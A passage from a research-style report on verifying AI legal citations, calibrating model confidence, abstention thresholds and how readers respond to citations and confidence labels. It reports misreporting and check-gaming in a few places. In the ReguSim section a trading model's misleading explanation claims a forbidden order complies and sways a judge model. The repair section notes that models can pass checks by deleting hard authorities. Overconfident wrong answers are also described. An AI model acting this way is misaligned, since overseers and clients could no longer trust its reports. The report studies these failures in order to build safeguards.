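The 97% accuracy is probably too optimistic for real documents. A model wrote the accurate descriptions just after reading the judgment, so the judgment usually supported them directly, and the seven models wrongly rejected only 2.2% of them on average. Lawyers often cite a case by analogy, or for a principle that readers have to infer from it. Verma used citations from real opinions and briefs, and most of the models it tested wrongly flagged more than 10%. The top scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, may also have had an advantage because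 it had extracted the examples on which the test descriptions were modelled.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since all seven were wrong on only 8 descriptions. A simple majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone, because at least four models were wrong on 4.7% of the descriptions. Flagging a description whenever any model marked it as inaccurate would have caught nearly every fault, but would also have flagged up to 15% of the accurate descriptions.

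### Newer models that search for themselves

In the tests by Verma and by Demir and Canbaz, the model received the source, but a checker used in practice has to find it. Liu and colleagues tested models that could search CourtListener and the web in several steps. They used excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 model-written case summaries.

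GPT-5 found 84% of the faults, but only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, running the newer Claude Opus 4.8, found 63% of the faults, but 76% of its flags were right, so it gave far fewer false alarms.

About a quarter of the citations in the test collection were faulty. An ordinary brief would have a smaller proportion, so a smaller share of the systems' flags would be correct. If 10% of citations were faulty and the systems wrongly flagged sound ones at the same rate as in the test, roughly half of Claude Code's flags and about a fifth of GPT-5's would be correct.

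Searching also takes time. The researchers allowed 30 steps per excerpt, and GPT-5 reached that limit on 30% of excerpts, although a typical excerpt contained only two case citations. GPT-5 often repeated searches that had already failed. Running out of steps caused 37% of the missed faults they examined. The longest brief they collected has more than 1,000 citations, so a practical tool would need to check them in small batches.

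The checkers also found more than ten citation errors that the briefs' human authors had made, so some apparent false alarms in tests like these may be real mistakes that nobody had noticed.

### Judges swayed by explanations

A checker may see the drafting model's reasons for a citation as well as the citation itself. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such reasons in a simulated stock market, where fixed software rules decide whether an order is allowed. The test used 256 orders that an earlier model had submitted with written explanations. The software had rejected half of them. In one misleading explanation for a rejected order, the trading model wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, well past the 10% daily limit, and then that its order complied with all the rules.

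Four newer models judged whether each order was allowed. The table gives the share of forbidden orders that they wrongly accepted:

| Judge | Account, rules and order only | With the trader's explanation | With the explanation and instructions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
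| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

The explanation raised Claude Fable's wrong acceptances from 8 to 19 out of 128, and explicit instructions to check the order cut them to 2. Claude Fable accepted all 128 permitted orders each time, so the drop didn't come from rejecting everything. For the other three models, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

These judges were checking trades, not citations, and the effect is clear for only one model. Still, it is easy to have the judge assess the claim and the source before showing it any argument that they match. Where a rule is exact, such as a limit on borrowing, ordinary software should apply it and pass the result to the judge. When Luo and colleagues showed the judges the software's decision, three of the four accepted fewer than 1% of forbidden orders, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still accepted 14%.

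Names also influenced the models in a separate test, in which the same four models looked for market manipulation in 900 synthetic trading records. The models' scores fell by 8 to 18 points out of 100 when neutral account names replaced ones that hinted at the trader's role. A simple statistical classifier, trained on 900 labelled examples, scored 89 on the neutral records, while the best language model scored 71. A compliance team with enough labelled examples may do better with a small purpose-built checker than with a language model.

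A model can also be a poor judge of its own work. When models compare summaries, they tend to favour the ones they wrote. The same bias could affect citation checks, so it is safer to have a different model check the draft. The second model won't be fully independent of the first. In the New York test, at least three of the seven models got the same description wrong 8.5% of the time, compared with about 1.5% if their errors had been unrelated.

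### Sending the results back to the model

Software can also use the check results to repair a draft before anyone reads it:

1. The model writes a draft with citations.
2. The checks run on each citation.
3. The model receives the draft again, with the results.
4. It corrects a description, narrows a claim, or deletes a citation.
5. The checks run again on the new draft.

Li and colleagues tried this on the 72 Chinese legal research reports that Qwen3.6 Plus had written using legislation and case search. In one version, they told the model only which sources the checker couldn't find or had found to be out of force. In the other, they also told it which citations misdescribed their source or didn't support the claim.

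| Feedback | Trust | Support | Citations of legislation | Citations of cases | Unsound citations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.49 | 849 | 146 | 255 |
| Existence only | 0.81 | 0.45 | 751 | 104 | 160 |
| Full | 0.89 | 0.42 | 748 | 74 | 90 |

The last column is the total number of citations multiplied by one minus the trust score. Full feedback removed nearly two-thirds of the unsound citations, while the number of sound ones fell only from about 740 to 730. Feedback only on whether the citations existed removed fewer unsound citations and left only about 695 sound ones.

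Li and colleagues also report that, after existence-only feedback, the remaining case citations scored lower on fidelity and applicability. Most of that drop comes from the scoring, because a case that the checker can't find gets full marks for both by default, and deleting such cases therefore lowers the averages. Among cases the checker could find, average fidelity was about 0.77 before the revision and 0.78 after it, so deleting invented cases did not correct the reports' misdescriptions of real ones.

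The gain from full feedback is probably smaller than it looks, because the same checking method supplied the feedback and graded the revised reports. If the checker wrongly accepts a citation, the feedback doesn't prompt the model to change it, and the revised report still gets full credit for it. A fairer test would have lawyers, or at least a different checker, grade the revised reports. Checking all 72 reports once cost about 10 yuan, or less than two US dollars, and took around two hours.

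Repair can also make a report worse in ways that the trust score doesn't measure. With full feedback, the reports cited half as many cases and their support score fell. A model can pass the check by deleting a difficult authority, or by keeping a claim and removing its citation. If the draft for the passenger's lawyer misdescribed section 108(c) of the Bankruptcy Code, the best repair would be to add the missing cut-off. Deleting the reference to the section would also pass every check, but it would turn an error that the lawyer could see into an omission. The software should therefore give the reviewer a list of everything the model removed.

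## Estimating confidence and deciding when not to answer

Some wrong answers will pass every citation check. A system can prevent many of them from doing harm by estimating how likely each answer is to be right, then withholding the doubtful ones or passing them to a person. This is called *abstention*, and the estimate is useful for it even if readers never see the number.

### The threshold for answering

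How sure a system should be depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *b* the benefit if it is, *c* the cost if it is wrong, and *r* the cost of referring the question to a person. (Here *c* is a cost, not the chance of catching an error, as it was in the formula for expected harm.) On average, answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* and referral is worth −*r*, so the system should answer only if

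*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > −*r*

Adding *c* to both sides gives *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c* − *r*, and therefore

*p* > (*c* − *r*) ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a right answer saves a lawyer one hour, a referral takes one hour, and a wrong answer takes 20 hours to put right. The confidence threshold for answering is then 19 ÷ 21, or about 0.90. It would be 0.67 if a wrong answer took 5 hours to put right and 0.98 if it took 100, so a question about a limitation period needs a higher threshold than one about a court fee. If a reviewer catches half of the wrong answers before they do harm, the average time lost to a wrong answer falls to about 10 hours and the threshold falls to 0.82.

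The probability has to cover the whole answer, including anything the answer leaves out. An answer that makes several claims is less likely to be entirely right than any one of its claims, just as a document's citations are less likely to all be right than any one of them.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The rule works only if the estimates match reality. In a system with good *calibration*, about 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort *N* answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps, weighting each group *g* by its size *n*:

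calibration error = sum over groups of (*n*_g ÷ *N*) × |share right in *g* − average confidence in *g*|

The *Brier score* uses each answer separately. With *p* for the stated confidence and *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = [(*p*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*p*_N − *y*_N)²] ÷ *N*

Lower is better for both. Suppose three systems give the same ten answers, eight right and two wrong, but with different confidence:

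| System | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% for all ten | 0 | 0.160 |
| Overconfident | 95% for all ten | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| Selective | 95% for seven right answers, 40% for the other three (one right, two wrong) | 0.055 | 0.070 |

The constant system's Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.160. The selective system's calibration error is 0.7 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |1/3 − 0.40| = 0.055.

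Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that any system can reach a calibration error of zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. Such a system is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, because it gives them all the same number.

With the lawyer's figures for time saved and lost and a threshold of 0.90, the constant system refers all ten questions and loses 10 hours. The overconfident system answers all ten, which saves 8 hours but loses 40. The selective system answers seven questions correctly and refers three, for a net gain of 4 hours, even though its calibration error is worse than the constant system's.

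A third measure, the AUROC, tests only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The selective system scores 0.94, and the other two score 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a number along with its answer. This works with any model and takes little extra computation. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Those are good scores, but the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. When the researchers kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, the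 confidence number for between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

Language models' stated confidence is usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tests, where an adviser most needs a warning, and were underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed how long a person would live and estimated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For the narrowest range, their average estimate was 34%, but the true probability was below 10%.

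Confidence scores also tend to bunch together. When Wang and colleagues gave three small open models mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of the responses had confidence scores below 50%, and even wrong answers got high scores. If a system gives nearly every answer a score of 90% or 95%, no threshold will separate its wrong answers from its correct ones.

A model's internal numbers may give a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict from those numbers how often a small language model would get a question right. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated well with actual accuracy (0.80), but the internal pattern behind the model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to the pattern that predicted accuracy. This method requires access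 to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial services don't have.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of models' stated confidence. It tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words from well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and estimated the probability that it was right.

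The table shows the two best models, the five worst, and a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column gives the Brier score each would have received by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
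| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, shared the best Brier score of 0.103 after rounding. Claude's unrounded score was slightly better, but the gap was much smaller than the variation between runs. The two models differed more clearly in the last column, where Claude beat its constant score by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so Claude's confidence did more to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

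The five worst models scored above 0.1875, the expected score of someone who picks one of four options at random and always states 25% confidence. This is a poor baseline for models of middling accuracy, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, which is worse. Of the five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

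None of the questions tests professional knowledge, so these scores don't show how well a model can judge its own answers about tax or contract law.

### Confident errors in Indian contract law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, the study in which three chatbots did worst on cases about a recent reform, provides some evidence on legal questions. Each chatbot also rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the study counted wrong verdicts given with a confidence of 9 or more.

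| | Wrong verdicts out of 60 | Wrong with confidence of 9 or more | Share of all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

The 31.7% figure covers the whole test, not only the recently amended law. But Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or higher on every answer it got wrong. It got five of the ten cases on the reform and related developments wrong, so its rate of confident errors there was 50%. In one of those five, it rated its confidence 10 out of 10 and treated the reform's application to older contracts as a settled question, although India's Supreme Court had recalled its ruling on that point. A firm that referred only answers rated below 9 for review would have caught none of Meta AI's errors.

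The prompt may have raised the ratings, because it told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. Even so, stated confidence is a poor safeguard against outdated law, since a model that has learned the old rule thoroughly may have no indication that the rule has changed.

### Reading token probabilities

Software can also combine the probabilities of the word fragments in an answer into a single score, usually by averaging their logarithms. This costs nothing extra, but many commercial services don't release the probabilities.

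The score measures certainty about wording as well as substance. "The claim is late" and "the claim is out of time" mean the same thing, but they split the probability between them, so each can score low even when the model consistently gives that answer. The score can also be high when the model's answers are inconsistent. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a very small model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with almost complete certainty, though the correct answer was B. When sampled five more times, the model answered D, A, B, D and C.

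A variant, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the confidence estimate. This avoids the problem with wording but still relies on the model's own knowledge.

A token score can even reverse its meaning when a setting changes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that when an 8-billion-parameter model answered directly, a higher probability for its final answer predicted that the answer was right, but when the same model reasoned step by step first, a higher probability predicted an error. Firms that use such a score should therefore retest it whenever they change the model or its settings.

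### Sampling several answers

Another approach is to put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this by meaning instead of wording:

1. The model answers the question about ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
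3. Software calculates the *semantic entropy* from the share *q* of answers in each group:

*H* = −(*q*₁ log *q*₁ + *q*₂ log *q*₂ + … )

Suppose the passenger's lawyer asks ten times whether the bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit. Six answers amount to "no", three to "yes" and one to "only if the airline agrees". Then *H* = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90, using natural logarithms. *H* would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

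Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for a score based on token probabilities and 0.70 for P(True). Semantic entropy needs no past cases with known answers, but it takes about ten times as much computation, plus whatever the comparisons require.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this by separating errors that varied between samples from errors that a model repeated in all 15. The figures are AUROC ranges for four small models on two sets of questions:

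| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, since an error that never varies has an entropy of about zero. The other two methods also did worse on these errors, which is more informative because the definition doesn't imply it. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones.

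Training models to follow instructions may make this worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for models that had only learned to predict text, and 0.51 for models with further training to follow instructions. Step-by-step reasoning reduces errors but can make the remaining ones harder to catch by resampling. Althoubi found that, across all the tests, reasoning cut the share of problems that the models mostly got wrong from 37% to 14%. But on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of two wrong answers matching rose from 38% to 51% when an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned first.

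Checking an answer with a different model is a better way to find repeated errors than asking the same model again. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues detected repeated errors better in every comparison when they added a second model's internal numbers to the first's.

In a retrieval-augmented system, answers can also agree because they draw on the same retrieved passages. If the search missed an exemption, all ten answers may agree perfectly even though the text behind them is incomplete. Repeating the search with differently worded queries, as well as repeating the answer, might find the exemption.

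### Setting a threshold from past cases

*Conformal* methods take any confidence score and use past cases to choose the cut-off. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied one to individual claims. Their score multiplies how closely a passage matches the search query by how closely the claim matches the passage, and takes the highest result for any passage. The procedure is as follows:

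1. Collect *n* past answers, split them into claims, and mark whether the sources support each one.
2. For each answer, record the highest score of any unsupported claim.
3. Sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest. Take the one at position (*n* + 1) × target, rounded up.
4. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off.

With nine past answers and a target of 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the second-highest of the nine scores. With a target of 95%, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth score, so the method deletes everything. A 95% target needs at least 19 past answers, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

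Conformal prediction is appealing because it mathematically guarantees that the share of new answers with no unsupported claims left will be at least the target, whatever confidence score is used. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds only on average, and only if the new questions come from the same mix as the old ones. An average of 95% could combine 99% on easy questions with 75% on hard ones. A firm that collected its cases from routine employment questions has no guarantee for cross-border tax, and a change in the law can also make past cases a poor guide.

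The guarantee also counts an empty answer as a success. The table shows Rehman and Yeh's results for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with a 95% target:

| Questions | Answers with any claims left | Share of those fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several steps) | 36% | 95% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 17% | 89% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 51% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of all answers met the standard, mostly because 83% were empty. Of the non-empty answers, 11% still contained an unsupported claim, compared with 35% without the filter. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws the same distinction between the chance of releasing a wrong answer and the error rate among released answers, which is the figure an adviser needs. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes a threshold that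 limits this error rate directly, by estimating it from past cases and adding a margin for chance.

These percentages are rough, because Rehman and Yeh used only 60 questions per set and each model judged the support for its own claims. If the score is based on similarity, a claim that reverses the rule may still pass. The method also checks support only against the retrieved passages, so it doesn't detect missing sources. In legal advice, deleting a low-scoring claim could remove the exception that made the rest of the answer right.

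### When the right authority is missing

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models abstain when the correct source is absent. The test uses 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions, each citing a case whose holding (the rule it decided) is blanked out. The model must choose the right holding from five. For 1,670 excerpts, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made a sixth option, "none of these", correct.

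Six models of the usual text-generating kind still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those excerpts. In a pilot, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. Its stated confidence averaged 91% on the wrong picks, just above the 90% threshold in the lawyer's example.

Demir also tested *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered excerpts, but it also abstained on 26% of the excerpts that contained the right one. The text-generating models abstained on fewer than 8% of those.

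Combining the two kinds of model reduced wrong citations. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all excerpts. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%. But unnecessary referrals, meaning excerpts sent to a person although the right holding was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. On these figures, the second model is worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary referral (9.7 ÷ 9.0), as it surely is for most legal work. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the excerpts to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less.

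These rates come from a multiple-choice test in which nearly a third of the questions had no right answer. Demir also ran the text-generating models at their lowest reasoning settings, and several were small, cheap versions. A stronger model with search might abstain more often, but it would face much the same problem if the search returned five plausible cases and missed the right one.

### Contradictory facts

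Sometimes a question can't be answered because the client's facts are incomplete or contradictory. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) made faulty versions of 91 US tax cases. In 78 versions, they removed a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income. In 108, they added a statement that contradicted another, such as "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" in a case that also had them filing separately. The models had to return the tax due, or no amount if the facts didn't determine it.

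They then asked the same models, in a separate request, whether the facts were complete and consistent. The table gives the results for the four models that were accurate on the original cases:

| Model | Right on original cases | Abstained on contradictions when solving | Flagged contradictions when checking | Wrongly flagged original cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
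| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |

When solving, these models abstained on at most 15% of the contradictory cases. In 63% to 76% of them, they returned the same tax as for the original case, as though the added sentence weren't there. When checking, they flagged 75% to 83% of the same contradictions. The other two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered without step-by-step reasoning and got most of the original cases wrong, so their behaviour when solving is harder to interpret.

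The solving results look somewhat worse than they might in a conversation, because the format allowed only a number, so a model couldn't give an answer and also mention the conflict. But software that feeds the result into a tax return would have the same restriction.

To remedy this, Sadowski and Chudziak ran the check alongside the calculation and discarded the answer whenever the check found a contradiction. The four models then abstained on 77% to 83% of the contradictory cases, and their accuracy on the original cases fell by at most about five percentage points. Solving each case three times and abstaining when the answers differed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases, though some of the models ran with no deliberate randomness, so their answers had little room to vary.

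The check was much weaker on less direct conflicts. It caught at least 95% of contradictions about filing status but only 30% to 59% of those about dependents. Some of those misses are defensible, since a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent. The check also didn't work for missing facts. Across all six models, it flagged something as missing in 80% of the original cases, often a detail such as age or blindness that can affect US tax. A firm that abstained every time this happened would leave most cases unanswered, so it would do better to list the facts each calculation requires and use ordinary software to confirm that the client has supplied them.

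## How readers react to citations and confidence signals

Even a careful system will give some wrong answers, and whether they do harm depends on the reader. Citations, warnings and confidence percentages help only if they lead readers to accept good answers and reject or correct bad ones. Researchers have tested this mostly on members of the public, often with medical questions, so the results apply to law and finance only by analogy.

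### Trust, reliance and accuracy

*Trust* is an attitude, which studies usually measure by asking people to rate an answer or a tool. *Reliance* means acting on the answer, for example by adopting it as one's own. Neither shows whether the reader's final decision was right, which is what matters to a client.

A compliance officer who distrusts a chatbot may still paste its answer into an email when pressed for time. A new display of citations or confidence estimates can also raise both trust and reliance without improving decisions, if readers accept more wrong answers along with more right ones.

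For yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, the effect is easy to calculate:

accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *q* is the share of the tool's answers that are right, *a* is the share of right answers that readers accept, and *b* is the share of wrong answers that they accept. If a display raises both *a* and *b* by 10 percentage points, accuracy (the share of answers that readers correctly accept or reject) changes by 10 × (2*q* − 1) points. That is a gain of 8 points if the tool is right 90% of the time and no gain if it is right half the time. Even when accuracy rises, readers accept more wrong answers than before, and in advice work accepting a wrong answer can do far more harm than rejecting a right one. A display promotes appropriate reliance if it widens the gap between *a* and *b*.

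### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per answer. The study's website found these by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer. Some participants instead saw unrelated links taken from other people's questions.

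Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues also report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for demographics, citations added 0.39 points to trust ratings and making them random subtracted 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points above none. Individual ratings typically varied by more than two points, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

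*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. Links and citations made participants trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Highlighting the system's confidence made participants less willing to trust or share the results, whether the stated confidence was high or low. Because trust fell in both cases, the confidence signal doesn't help readers tell sound answers from doubtful ones.

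Specialists have also favoured answers with sources, in a case where the sources were better. Carl, Hetz and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a retrieval-augmented chatbot for urology. UroBot's answers included references to exact pages of medical guidelines and previews of the source text. Thirty urologists assessed both tools on ten cancer cases:

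| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiability of sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot for trust. That preference was reasonable, since UroBot gave better recommendations, and 28% of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or didn't exist. But the study changed the search, the references and the display at once, so it can't show how much the previews contributed. The percentages also describe the tools' recommendations, not the treatment decisions urologists would have made with them. A test of the display would give two groups of urologists the same recommendations, one group with previews and one without, and compare their decisions.

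### How often readers check

Participants in the ChatGPT experiment checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. About 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. A "check" meant hovering over the citation number, which displayed the web address, so the share who read a source was probably lower. Participants were answering a paid survey about questions they had chosen themselves, and few had much reason to investigate.

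People who checked the citations gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check, but seeing an unconvincing web address could also have lowered the rating. The experiment randomised the citations but not who checked them, so it can't separate the two explanations. Finding a random citation didn't noticeably reduce participants' trust in the answers that followed.

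Clicks are also uncommon in ordinary web search. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior by sharply reducing clicks* describes a study in which the click rate for links inside Google's AI-written summaries was 7.4% on desktop computers and 19% on phones.

People describe themselves as more careful than the click data suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they checked its answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The two findings are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check sometimes. A firm that wants to know whether its staff open sources should therefore look at usage logs as well as ask them.

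Checking sources seems to help readers who do it. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, although they still accepted some wrong answers.

### What readers think a confidence score means

In the same survey, 77% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence about a legal matter, and 72% said the same about financial planning. But few had asked a chatbot for a confidence rating, and readers may not agree on what such a rating means.

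Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about designs that displayed confidence as a label or a percentage. Some interviewees took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

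How an adviser reviews a memo can depend on how they interpret its confidence label. Take a memo that makes ten claims and is labelled "85% confident". An adviser who reads this as the chance that the whole memo is right would expect most such memos to contain no errors. One who reads it as the share of claims that are right would expect one or two errors in this memo. A clearer label would give the system's measured accuracy, such as "85 of the last 100 answers to similar questions were entirely correct".

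Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. For example, one gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The screenshot had either no indicator or one of five kinds:

- a "high" or "low" confidence label
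- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The researchers showed high and low confidence on both right and wrong answers. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. The gap between right and wrong answers was almost the same, with average ratings also at 3.77 and 3.62. The arbitrary indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, although neither had much effect.

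Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but participants in the experiment gave percentages the lowest trust ratings. The differences between displays were small, and many displays did no better or worse than showing nothing. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust.

Participants judged a static picture, so they couldn't open any sources, and the researchers measured opinions instead of decisions. The experiment is good evidence about first impressions but weak evidence of what people would do with a working tool and a real problem.

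### Uncertainty for the answer, the step or the word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured decisions as well as opinions. They gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search Google before answering.

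A control group of 48 saw no uncertainty information, and three other groups of 48 saw it in different forms. One saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. For the last group, the software shaded uncertain words red. The results below are estimates from the study's statistical model:

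| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy of participants' answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The word-level display raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, which by the formula above should leave accuracy unchanged when half the answers are wrong. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same shift would raise accuracy by nearly five points, though people might behave differently with a model they had found reliable. Another set of estimates in the paper is less favourable, with agreement rising 11 points for wrong answers, from 47% to 58%, and six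 for right ones.

The shading may have increased agreement because a model assigns high probabilities to most of its words, which leaves most of the text unmarked. Readers may wrongly take the lack of shading as a sign that the text is correct.

People who saw the step-level display checked less than the control group, with about 43% fewer clicks on links and 28% fewer web searches. One participant explained that the tool had already summarized the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without going elsewhere. This group still searched about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right, so the diagram may have helped them direct some of their searches to answers that needed checking.

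Accuracy was about the same as in the control group, so checking less did no measurable harm here. It would still worry a law firm, because the same model produced both the diagram and the answer. A lawyer who studies the diagram instead of opening the statute has no independent check on either.

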